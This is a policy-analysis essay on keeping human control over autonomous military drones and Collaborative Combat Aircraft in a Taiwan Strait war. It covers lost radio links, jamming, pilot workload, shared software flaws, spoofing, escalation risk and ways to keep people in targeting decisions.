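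His argument about speed is strongest for defence against missiles and for close dogfights, where a second's delay can decide the outcome. It is weaker at long range, where the pilot spends most of the time working out whose aircraft the other one is, and faster software helps only if it has better information. Removing the person wouldn't have saved the British Tornado that the Patriot battery shot down in 2003, because the software had misidentified it.

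Since leaving office, Kendall has returned to the larger claim. Discussing a book he wrote about future war, he told Air & Space Forces Magazine that once machines can do these jobs better than people, "the machines are going to do the job". The Congressional Research Service more cautiously suggests to Congress that future CCAs may respond to changes in a battle faster and more effectively than human operators, and that members may want to weigh the risks of relying on that ability. With its present promise, the Air Force rejects Kendall's conclusion, or at least postpones it.

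### How much a fighter pilot can handle

Public evidence on pilots' workload with CCAs is thin. Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* reports that one pilot directed one drone in the October flight, half the planning assumption of two drones per pilot. The Air Force didn't disclose the manoeuvres, combat tasks or software, and published no workload scores. The flight therefore shows that the link and commands worked, but not how much attention the pilot had left for the F-22.

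The wargames that CSIS cites in favour of the programme don't show how many aircraft one pilot can direct either. David Ochmanek of RAND, who ran a series of them for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, summed up the result by saying that the United States "gets its ass handed to it", which is a reason to want more aircraft.

The best description of pilots' experience comes from the panel Cantwell covered. Pilots who tried the system early wanted as much information as possible and detailed control of the drones. As they practised, especially in simulators, they grew more confident and asked for less data, which reduced their mental load. The officers were speaking for a programme they run, and they gave no drone numbers, error rates or scores. Still, their account fits the OFFSET experiment, where selecting individual robots tired the commanders.

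But a pilot who asks for less data also has less to check the software with, which was the Patriot crew's problem. Kendall said at a roundtable after he left office that pilots need to build up a basis for trust over time through simulations and exercises, C4ISRNET reports. That would help only if the exercises include cases where the drone is wrong, because pilots who see only correct identifications get no practice at rejecting wrong ones.

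The two-to-one ratio is well below the seven to twelve robots per operator in earlier studies, but those operators had no aircraft of their own to fly. Suppose a decision about a drone's target takes a full minute of attention, and a pilot in combat can spare the drones a fifth of the time. The decision then takes five minutes, and two jets closing at 30 km a minute would have met long before. If the decision takes ten seconds of attention, the pilot finishes it in 50 seconds, while the jets close by 25 km. A pilot can manage that if the cockpit displays make the choice easy. In 2025, a House committee asked the Air Force for a briefing on those displays, according to the Congressional Research Service.

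A second crew member could take over the drones, but the F-22, which will be the first fighter to direct CCAs, has only one seat.

### If jammers cut the link to the fighter

A CCA close to its pilot is much more likely to stay in contact than a drone boat is. Suppose a fighter and an enemy jamming aircraft are 120 km apart, with equal transmitters, and the CCA flies between them. When the CCA is 20 km from the fighter and 100 km from the jammer, the fighter's signal reaches it 25 times as strong as the jammer's. At the halfway point the two are equal. When the CCA is 80 km from the fighter and 40 km from the jammer, the jammer's signal is four times as strong. The jamming ship's signal was 1,600 times as strong as the relay aircraft's when the attack drones were beside the ship and 400 km from the relay.

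Good antennas would improve these figures for the pilot. But CCAs are supposed to fly ahead of the fighters and take the risks that would otherwise fall on a pilot, so the jets in the most danger would also have the weakest radio links.

Nobody new inherits the authority when jammers cut the link. The pilot still has it and can't use it, unless another fighter or a relay can reach the CCA. Whether the jet may still shoot depends on what the pilot did beforehand:

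- If the pilot had ordered it to shoot down one particular aircraft, it can finish the attack as a semi-autonomous weapon, and no senior review is necessary. The missile doesn't need the pilot either, since the CCA itself sends the updates.
- If the pilot had picked out a flight of four enemy fighters, the directive probably gives the same answer, because a flight counts as a specific target group.
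- If the pilot had told the jet to attack anything hostile in a block of airspace, the jet would choose its own targets, and the Pentagon would need to put it through senior review.

The Air Force probably doesn't mean its promise literally. An operator who can't reach the jet isn't in command of it "at all times", so a literal reading would be stricter than the directive and would require a CCA that loses its link to hold its fire even against a target its pilot has approved. The July statement doesn't cover lost links, and earlier projects suggest that engineers have thought about them. CSIS lists among the programme's precursors a DARPA project called CODE, which developed software to let several drones work together in contested airspace under one operator.

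The 2024 CSIS paper also said that moving CCAs from human control over every target to true autonomous weapons could be a "relatively minor software update", though getting approval for it would be hard. At the time, the government hadn't said whether CCAs would go through senior review. The Air Force now consistently calls them semi-autonomous, so it presumably thinks they are exempt from that review.

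Officers on Cantwell's panel want to fly, send the manufacturer their complaints and have improved software the next day. This is a sensible way to fix a jet that flies in the wrong place, but if an update changes which aircraft the software marks as hostile, no reviewer will have checked the change overnight.

### If the pilot is shot down or turns home

A CCA can survive the loss of the fighter that commands it. Someone then has to take it over, most obviously another pilot in the same formation. Fighter pilots fly in groups of four and agree beforehand who leads if the leader is lost, so the Air Force could have them also agree who takes over the drones.

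Each pilot's workload grows as fighters are lost. Four fighters with two CCAs each have eight drones among them. If Chinese forces shoot down one fighter and all the drones survive, the three remaining pilots have nearly three drones each. After a second loss, they have four each, while also trying to avoid being shot down themselves. Cummings and Mitchell's results would put the limit at between three and six drones for an operator who could otherwise control ten, and those operators weren't evading missiles.

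Handing over the controls also leaves open whether the lost pilot's permissions to fire still stand. Suppose that pilot had told a CCA to shoot down an aircraft once it came within 50 km, and the aircraft is now at 60 km. The pilot who takes over has never looked at it. If the permission stands, the CCA will fire about 20 seconds later at a target judged only by someone who may be dead. If it lapses, the new pilot must start again and may lose the shot. The safer rule is that the permission lapses unless the CCA has already launched the missile. As far as the available statements show, the Air Force has published no rule on this, and it matters for Kendall's question about whom to hold responsible.

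A pilot who turns home for lack of fuel can hand over control of the CCAs in an orderly way if someone is available to take it. In the early years that would probably be another F-22 pilot. In 2025 senators asked for plans to bring the F-35 into CCA operations, which would widen the choice. Control could also pass to an operator on the ground or aboard a larger aircraft farther back. The Air Force will probably need such operators anyway. Officers on Cantwell's panel said CCAs might take off from different bases than the fighters and meet them in the air, and someone has to be in charge of the CCAs until they meet. If the handover from the ground to the pilot works on every sortie, the same equipment could return control to the ground when the fighter is gone.

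None of this requires senior review as long as a person takes over the authority and chooses the targets. Review is also unnecessary if a CCA with no one to command it flies to a meeting point or returns home. It becomes necessary if the Air Force wants the jet to keep fighting and choose its own targets. This is a tempting feature because the jet would still have its missiles and be close to the enemy.

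### If a missile is already on its way

Suppose a Chinese fighter launches a missile from 40 km away. At an average speed of 1 km a second, it would arrive in 40 seconds, or sooner if its target is flying towards it. The pilot will be busy during that time, and several CCAs in the formation may have something useful to do.

Most of a CCA's options in those seconds don't involve firing. It can turn away, drop decoys or jam the missile's radar. Jamming a missile needs no senior review, and the Air Force's promise is about releasing weapons, so a designer can let the jet do all of this by itself without breaking that promise.

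Shooting down the incoming missile would be a weapon release, even though it kills nobody. A CCA that protected itself under a pilot's supervision might qualify for one of the directive's defensive exemptions, since a missile is materiel. The case is less clear when the CCA protects the F-22 beside it, because the exemption for vehicles with people aboard seems aimed at defences like the Phalanx, which sit on the ship they protect. Approval might therefore be easier for a CCA that defends itself than for one that defends a pilot.

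Shooting back at the Chinese fighter is different because there is a person in it. None of the defensive exemptions clearly covers that, so a CCA that returned fire without asking the pilot would need senior review. The pilot could avoid the need for review by designating the enemy fighter, or its whole flight, as a target before anyone fired. Many enemy aircraft that get within 40 km would already be designated, so this case would be less common than it sounds.

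Here too the decision is made earlier, by whoever wrote the jet's automatic responses and whoever switched them on for that flight, and nobody takes over the pilot's authority. Admiral Paparo's view that people may rely more on machines when defending lives would support an automatic shot that saves a pilot. The Air Force's July sentence makes no exception for defence. If that rule stops a CCA from firing in time to save itself, the loss is about $28 million and no one dies. But a pilot could die if it stops the CCA from firing in time to save the F-22, and it's hard to believe the Air Force would keep to the rule for long.

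### Why approval is easier to keep than at sea

A CCA costs as much as about 800 LUCAS drones, so there will be far fewer of them, and a person can give each one more attention. If each jet carries two missiles, a pilot with two CCAs has four release decisions to make per sortie. In the raid that Pettyjohn and Campbell describe, 100 drones might need a hundred decisions within a few minutes. The CCA's price has unintentionally helped preserve human control. Early Air Force research aimed at an uncrewed jet for $3 million, according to CSIS, and Kendall opposed restoring that target. At that price, the Air Force could have bought about nine for every one it can afford now, and assigning only two to a pilot would have looked wasteful.

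CCAs are also reusable. One that holds its fire can land, refuel and try again the next day, whereas a one-way drone that holds its fire is lost for nothing. A commander who requires a CCA to get permission before shooting therefore loses only the missed shot. In the meantime, the jet can still pass on sensor data or draw fire away from the pilots.

A pilot has to be near enough to a Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) to command it, which puts the pilot in danger. The CCA lets the pilot stay farther from the enemy than before, but every extra kilometre between the two aircraft weakens the link. The drone boats and one-way drones have such long links partly to keep their operators out of that danger.

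CCAs could lose the advantage of a nearby pilot if Chinese missiles destroy the fighters at their bases. Members of the House Armed Services Committee warned in 2026 that Chinese long-range weapons threaten American bases along the first island chain, and suggested that later CCAs might need the range to fly from the continental United States. General Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force chief of staff, told Breaking Defense that CCAs will probably hop from base to base across the Pacific, and that they have enough range to do so. Spreading them out would save many of them from an opening missile strike, but it wouldn't protect the F-22s on the main runways. If those were destroyed, the Air Force would have drones ready to fly but no pilots near them in the air. An operator on the ground could send them up, but the control link would be hundreds of kilometres long and exposed to the same jamming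 that cuts off the drones below.

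## Whether commanders would let cut-off weapons fire

The argument's last premise is that commanders would let weapons fire even after losing contact with them. The choice is hardest with one-way drones, which can't be saved for a later mission. Indo-Pacific Command hasn't said what it would do, so the best evidence is the drawbacks of each choice and what officers have done with similar weapons.

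### Four orders and what they cost

A drone that has lost its link can't receive orders, so the commander has to decide before launch what it will do, by choosing its lost-link setting. The commander can *hold* the raid on the ground until the jamming eases, *recall* any drone that loses contact, have it *wait* near the fleet for a link, or *release* it to attack inside preset limits. Recalling a one-way drone means ditching it.

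The table compares these orders for 100 one-way drones sent to the outer layer without missiles. It uses a rate of 0.025 ships damaged per drone, derived from Pettyjohn and Campbell's estimates. As in the earlier examples, 30 drones keep a link and 70 lose it, and the area holds 240 invasion ships and 9 that the commander should spare. The table assumes that operators check the 30 linked drones and make no mistakes, and that any drone released without a link attacks whatever ship it meets.

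The other figures are guesses. Half of the drones waiting near the fleet survive for an hour, and three in ten of those regain a link. Chinese strikes destroy a fifth of the drones held on the ground before the next chance to use them.

| Order | Drones allowed to attack | Invasion ships damaged | Attacks on ships to be spared | Drones left afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the raid | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
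| Recall if cut off | 30 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a link | About 40 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Release inside limits | 100 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0 |

If the weapons were reusable boats, a recall would bring many of the 70 home, and it would look much better.

Letting the cut-off drones fire triples the damage, but the gain is fewer than two ships. The drones also attack 1.3 ships that the commander wanted to spare. The two figures are close because the drones' warheads are so small that only one hit in five disables a warship, while a single hit would probably sink a fishing boat. This tradeoff depends heavily on the other traffic. If the area contains 2 ships that the commander wants to spare instead of 9, the number of mistaken attacks falls to 0.3, and if it contains 60, the number rises to 7.

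Having cut-off drones ditch sacrifices less damage when the commander also has missiles. The 50 Harpoons in Pettyjohn and Campbell's raid damage about eight ships without needing a link. If the commander fires them and has the cut-off drones ditch, the raid does about a sixth less damage than it would with every weapon released. Without the Harpoons, ditching those drones reduces the damage by more than two-thirds. Taiwan's order of 400 Harpoons would last for eight such raids, so the pressure to let cut-off drones attack would grow as the missiles ran out. By then, the defenders would probably also know less about the other ships in the area.

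### Reasons to release

Drones held on the ground may never fly, because Chinese aircraft would be hunting for their launchers. If strikes destroy a fifth of the drones before the next opportunity, waiting is better only if the survivors do at least a quarter more damage per drone than they would have done today. Suppose a commander has 100 drones and requires human approval for each attack, and the jamming eases so that half the drones keep a link instead of 30 in 100. The 80 survivors then make 40 approved attacks instead of 30, so waiting was right. But a commander willing to let the drones attack without approval could have made 100 attacks on the first day.

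A landing is also hard to undo. A drone that disables a landing ship before it unloads keeps its troops off the beach, but hitting the ship on its way home only reduces the next load. An officer who holds back on the first day is relying on the army ashore to cope with the troops who get through.

The need for speed is a weaker reason to let drones fire on their own at landing ships than it is in air combat. Landing ships move at about 15 knots, so a person has time to decide whether to attack one before it arrives. A drone over the outer layer would act alone because nobody could communicate with it, even if there were plenty of time to decide.

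Fear of falling behind rivals may still affect the decision. In an interview with the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, Paul Scharre, a CNAS analyst who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, recalled a question from Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary. Work had asked how the United States would respond if its rivals handed decisions to machines that decided badly but faster. The April 2026 targeting doctrine reflects the same fear.

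Commanders also have decades of practice with automatic weapons, but limited wartime experience with them. Horowitz told Schneider that about 40 militaries have used these weapons since the early 1980s, mostly to shoot down incoming missiles. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that crews have not used the automatic modes widely in wars.

The technology is also shifting from fixed rules to trained models. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, notes that Patriot and the Navy's Aegis air-defence system follow fixed rules, so engineers can trace why an input led to an output. Nobody can reliably predict how a trained recognition model will behave in conditions unlike its training data.

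### Reasons to hold

In the 1980s the US Navy fielded a weapon much like a cut-off drone, a version of the Tomahawk cruise missile that could fly several hundred kilometres and then search for a Soviet warship by itself. The flight could take half an hour, long enough for the target to leave and another ship to take its place. The Navy retired the missile in the 1990s without ever firing it in combat, partly because officers doubted that it would find the right ship. This is good evidence that naval officers dislike weapons that search for targets far away, but those officers never had to decide whether to fire one at an approaching invasion fleet.

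Officers have also pulled back from automatic weapons during a war. Scharre (2016) writes in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that after a Patriot battery shot down the British Tornado in 2003, the army kept its Patriots on standby to prevent automatic attacks. This precaution depended on crews knowing which mode their battery was in, and it failed. When a battery reported an incoming missile, its operator brought the battery to "ready", apparently without realising that it was in automatic mode. It fired at once and hit the American F/A-18.

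Those two shootdowns were 18 per cent of the Patriots' 11 engagements in that war. In a third incident, an American F-16 pilot destroyed the radar of a Patriot battery that had locked onto his aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties among 60 Patriot batteries, so there were many opportunities for even a very rare fault to kill someone. Taiwanese drone boats, allied submarines and American aircraft would be crossing the Strait during a hellscape raid, and no operator could correct a cut-off drone that misidentified one of them as an invader.

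Officers also have reason to distrust new weapons. Horowitz (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that people tend to trust a new technology too much at first, and may later trust it less than it deserves. Officers who have read about the drone boats off California might instead start out suspicious. Scharre also found a strong belief among senior officers that a human should stay in the loop.

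A shortage of drones gives commanders another reason to wait. An officer with enough drones for only nine raids may not want to use one of them on militia boats carrying radar reflectors. Waiting for a better picture of the fleet might save more drones than Chinese strikes would destroy in the meantime.

Commanders answer to political leaders, who would be trying to keep a war between two nuclear powers from going nuclear. Horowitz argues that states confident they could retaliate after a nuclear first strike are less likely to take dangerous risks with AI in their nuclear forces. An American underwater drone could weaken China's confidence if it sank a Chinese submarine carrying nuclear missiles. That is unlikely in the shallow Strait, but more likely if planners moved the kill boxes towards the deeper waters where such submarines patrol. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that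 people, not AI, should control nuclear weapons, but their agreement doesn't cover what a conventional drone may attack.

A president could therefore insist on approving the area of every kill box, or forbid cut-off weapons near the mainland. In either case, the decision to release might not be the commander's.

### The same flaw in every drone

Drones with the same software may all make the same mistake, whereas soldiers will make different ones. Scharre advises armed forces to consider how much damage all weapons of one type could do at once before anyone could stop them. He argues that a human in the loop limits this damage because, even if the person doesn't prevent the first error, they can stop the next attack.

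Suppose a campaign uses 1,000 drones and each has a 2 per cent chance of attacking a ship it should spare. If the errors are independent, about 20 drones will attack the wrong ship, and the total will nearly always be between 10 and 30, which a commander could plan around. If the errors instead come from one flaw that has a 2 per cent chance of affecting every drone, the average is still 20, but 98 campaigns in 100 will have no errors. In the other two, all 1,000 drones will attack ships they should spare, which could be a catastrophe.

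Ordinary testing can easily miss a flaw like that. A statistical rule of thumb is:

Highest plausible failure rate = 3 ÷ number of trials without a failure

Engineers need about 300 trials without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the failure happens less than once in a hundred. But to detect a flaw that all the drones share, the trials have to cover different conditions. Flying 300 identical drones over calm water on one afternoon tests only one set of conditions, so it is closer to one trial than to 300.

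Shared faults have already stopped groups of machines. Scharre writes that when eight F-22s crossed the International Date Line on their first deployment to the Pacific, all their onboard computers shut down because testing hadn't covered the crossing. In the Navy's May 2025 trial, one software failure left about 30 boats idle. But the few test records that are public don't seem to include a case in which a whole group of armed drones attacked the wrong targets.

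An enemy can look for such a flaw. Scharre describes an experiment in which researchers fed image-recognition software patterns that looked like static to people, and the software identified them as animals or other objects with more than 99.6 per cent confidence. A high confidence threshold would not have stopped those mistakes. If a ditched drone floated ashore in China, engineers there could study its software and work out which decoys would fool it. They could then use the same decoys against every drone of that model.

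*Spoofing*, or sending false data, could have a similar effect. If Chinese transmitters convinced every drone that it was 20 km west of its true position, all their kill boxes would shift 20 km east, towards Taiwan. Hijacking the drones would be worse but harder, because the enemy would have to break the codes that protect the drones' orders or get into the software before launch. A hijacked drone would obey an order to attack friendly ships if the order carried the right code, while a person would probably question it.

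Scharre describes an American F-15E crew catching a mistake at the last moment during the 1999 air campaign over Kosovo. The crew was steering a missile by its camera towards what they thought was a Serbian radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture cleared and showed what looked like a church steeple. With about three seconds left, the weapons officer began turning the missile into an empty field. A crew can do that only while the link works. But if an operator had lost contact with 70 of 100 drones and the first pictures showed ferries marked as landing ships, the operator could still call off the other 30 and warn the commander not to launch another raid, although the 70 out of contact would carry on.

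The Pentagon could limit the damage from a shared flaw by buying recognition software from two companies and installing each program on half the drones in every raid. It would have to pay for a second program, and the two would still share a weakness if both companies had trained them on the same pictures.

### When China's drones act alone too

In June 2024 Zhu Fenglian, a spokeswoman for China's Taiwan Affairs Office, said that promoting the hellscape plan sent a very dangerous signal, according to China Daily. Later that month Wu Qian, the defence ministry spokesman, called the plan madness and told Taiwan's independence supporters they would end up as "an abandoned chess piece", the Russian news agency TASS reported. The Chinese army's main newspaper predicted that Taiwan's defenders would be dead before American help arrived.

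Easton reports that some Chinese specialists see hellscape partly as a ploy to weaken China's will to attack and force it to spend money on defences. If they are right, it matters what Beijing believes American drones will do when jammed. Washington has a reason to stay vague, because a public promise that cut-off drones would hold their fire would reassure allies but also show the Chinese navy that jamming is enough to protect the fleet.

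China is also building drone swarms. The Jamestown Foundation's *PLA Unveils New Unmanned Weapons Aimed at Taiwan at the Zhuhai Airshow* reports a Chinese claim that Taiwan would gain nothing from American drones because China's army already has better technology, more factories and larger stocks. In 2020 a state-owned electronics company demonstrated a truck that launches drones from 48 tubes. At the 2024 Zhuhai airshow, Chinese industry displayed the Jiutian, a large jet drone designed to release smaller ones in flight.

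Little is public about how much freedom Chinese commanders would give these weapons. In 2018 China told the expert group in Geneva that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defined them as weapons that nobody can stop once started and that learn on their own beyond what people expect. A swarm with an off switch would fall outside that definition, even if jamming made the switch useless.

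If both sides let their drones act on their own, the drones could react to each other in ways nobody planned. Scharre compares this to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 10 per cent within minutes. Investigators and researchers disagree about the cause, but trading programs reacting to one another at least made it worse. Stock exchanges have *circuit breakers* that halt trading when prices move too fast, and these tripped more than 1,000 times on one day in August 2015, but two countries at war have no equivalent that can halt the fighting for both of them.

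A "flash war" in the Strait would be most dangerous before an invasion. Suppose American and Chinese drone boats are patrolling close together during a crisis, all programmed to fire back if attacked. One boat mistakes a collision for an attack and fires, the others respond, and within minutes both sides have lost boats although neither government has decided to fight. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that an officer can make sense of an order to defend the ship without starting a war, but he doubts that software would understand the consequences in the same way. CSET's *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*, a Georgetown University study, also warns of accidental escalation when people use systems whose failures they don't understand.

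An unplanned fight between drone boats would change much less after China has launched an invasion than before. Attack drones are also slow enough that officers would have time to notice a chain of attacks, even if they couldn't reach every drone. The serious risk during the war is that the fighting spreads, for example if drones attack a neutral warship or a Chinese port.

Horowitz proposes an agreement on incidents with autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet agreement to prevent dangerous encounters at sea. It would give the two sides a forum for exchanging information about the systems they deploy. That could help in a crisis between patrolling boats, but it would be much less useful once shooting started, when neither side would want to explain how its weapons choose targets.

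Software could also provide a partial safeguard. A Belfer Center report mentions automated warning systems that pause attacks when they detect signs of risk. Drones that have lost contact with their operators but can still communicate with one another might stop if, say, a third of them had picked targets outside the area where the fleet should be. However, the enemy could try to trigger the pause.

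### The case that armed forces will be careful

Defenders of these weapons reply with Horowitz's point that commanders' own lives depend on weapons that work. CNA's *AI and Autonomy in War*, a 2018 study from a research centre that works for the US Navy, adds that common fears about such weapons either assume capabilities the technology does not yet have or ignore the checks on any use of force. It rates the danger those feared scenarios pose to civilians and friendly troops as low.

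Crews of one-way drones would have less to learn from than the US Navy crews that some researchers have proposed as a model for managing autonomous weapons. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on accidents caused by military software, cites the excellent safety records of the Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers and submarines. Researchers attribute these records partly to a culture that defers to expertise and learns from failures. Submarine crews practise with the same boat for years and learn from small failures along the way, whereas each one-way drone flies once and, if its link has failed, can't report what went wrong.

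The recognition software would also be much simpler than the AI systems that worry the public. Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, Horowitz and Kahn say a weapon needs a narrow model that does one well-defined job. It isn't clear what a general-purpose language model would add at present, and it would greatly increase the testing needed. A narrow program can't invent goals of its own, which should reassure anyone who imagines a chatbot choosing targets. But the drones could still share a flaw, such as all misidentifying the same type of ferry.

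The incentive to be careful may not be enough, because a war over Taiwan could come while the drones were still new, when Horowitz himself argues that overconfidence is a risk. Although militaries want weapons that work, they also want them before the war starts. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) rejects the idea that countries are in a true AI arms race, but warns that believing in one could lead them to cut corners on testing.

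### Would they fire?

During a landing, most commanders would probably let cut-off drones attack an approaching invasion fleet if a recent report had fixed its position, few other ships were near and the Harpoons were running out. Holding the drones back would mean giving up a clear chance to stop troops in order to avoid a small risk to other ships.

Commanders are less likely to let cut-off weapons fire in other situations. Before the shooting starts, an officer would have little to gain from giving a cut-off boat permission to attack, and might start a war by doing so. In later weeks, with relief ships on the move, the case for letting the drones fire would depend on information the commander might no longer have. Near the mainland, political leaders might refuse permission whatever the commander wanted. On the first day, with plenty of missiles left, a commander could hold the cut-off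 drones back, but might let them fire anyway to help stop the first wave.

The Pentagon's choice of drones may also take this decision away from commanders before the war begins. If it buys drones that can only ditch when they lose contact, no commander can let them attack on their own. If it buys drones that search and attack by default, a tired crew may let them do so simply by leaving the setting alone, the kind of mistake made by the Patriot crew that hit the F/A-18.

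### Ways to keep people in the decision

More operators on Taiwan would help most near the beach, where links are short. They would do little for the outer layer, where most of the drones would have no link. By the earlier estimate, 43 people could lock drones onto a wave of twenty landing craft, so covering five beaches in three shifts would take about 645. That is a small number for an army, but Pettyjohn and Campbell say Taiwan's forces are chronically short of people and unevenly trained. They also expect Chinese airborne troops to attack the coastal defenders from behind, so the operators would need protection. American operators would have to be on Taiwan before the war.

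Crews could also fire more missiles. The 70 cut-off drones in the example would damage 1.75 ships if every ship they met belonged to the invasion fleet. Doing the same damage with Harpoons would take about 11 more of them. At about $1.4 million each, they would cost some $15 million, compared with $2.5 million for the drones. Over nine raids, the extra cost would be a little over $110 million, or about 0.2% of the $54 billion request for drones.

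A Harpoon also acts alone after launch, but for minutes instead of hours. The main obstacle to using more Harpoons is supply rather than money. Nine raids would use about 100 additional missiles, a quarter of Taiwan's order, and industry builds them slowly.

No one approves each target a mine hits, but the defenders choose where to lay mines and can chart them. Pettyjohn and Campbell report that Taiwan has four minelaying ships and plans to expand the fleet to 14. Drones could lay mines too. Mines would mainly protect the approaches to the beaches, since mining much of the outer layer would close it to Taiwan's own boats and to relief ships. To lay them in time, the government would also have to decide before the invasion, when it might still hope to avoid war.

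Finally, weapons that disable themselves can still be useful without attacking. A drone that loses contact could fly on towards the fleet and ditch a kilometre short of the first ship it detects. Chinese crews couldn't tell it from the 30 drones that still had operators, so they would have to use an interceptor on it. The 70 cut-off drones, which together would cost less than two Harpoons, might have damaged 1.7 ships if they had been allowed to attack. The commander would give up that damage, but the raid would keep much of its power to exhaust the fleet's defences, and no drone would attack a ship without an operator's approval.
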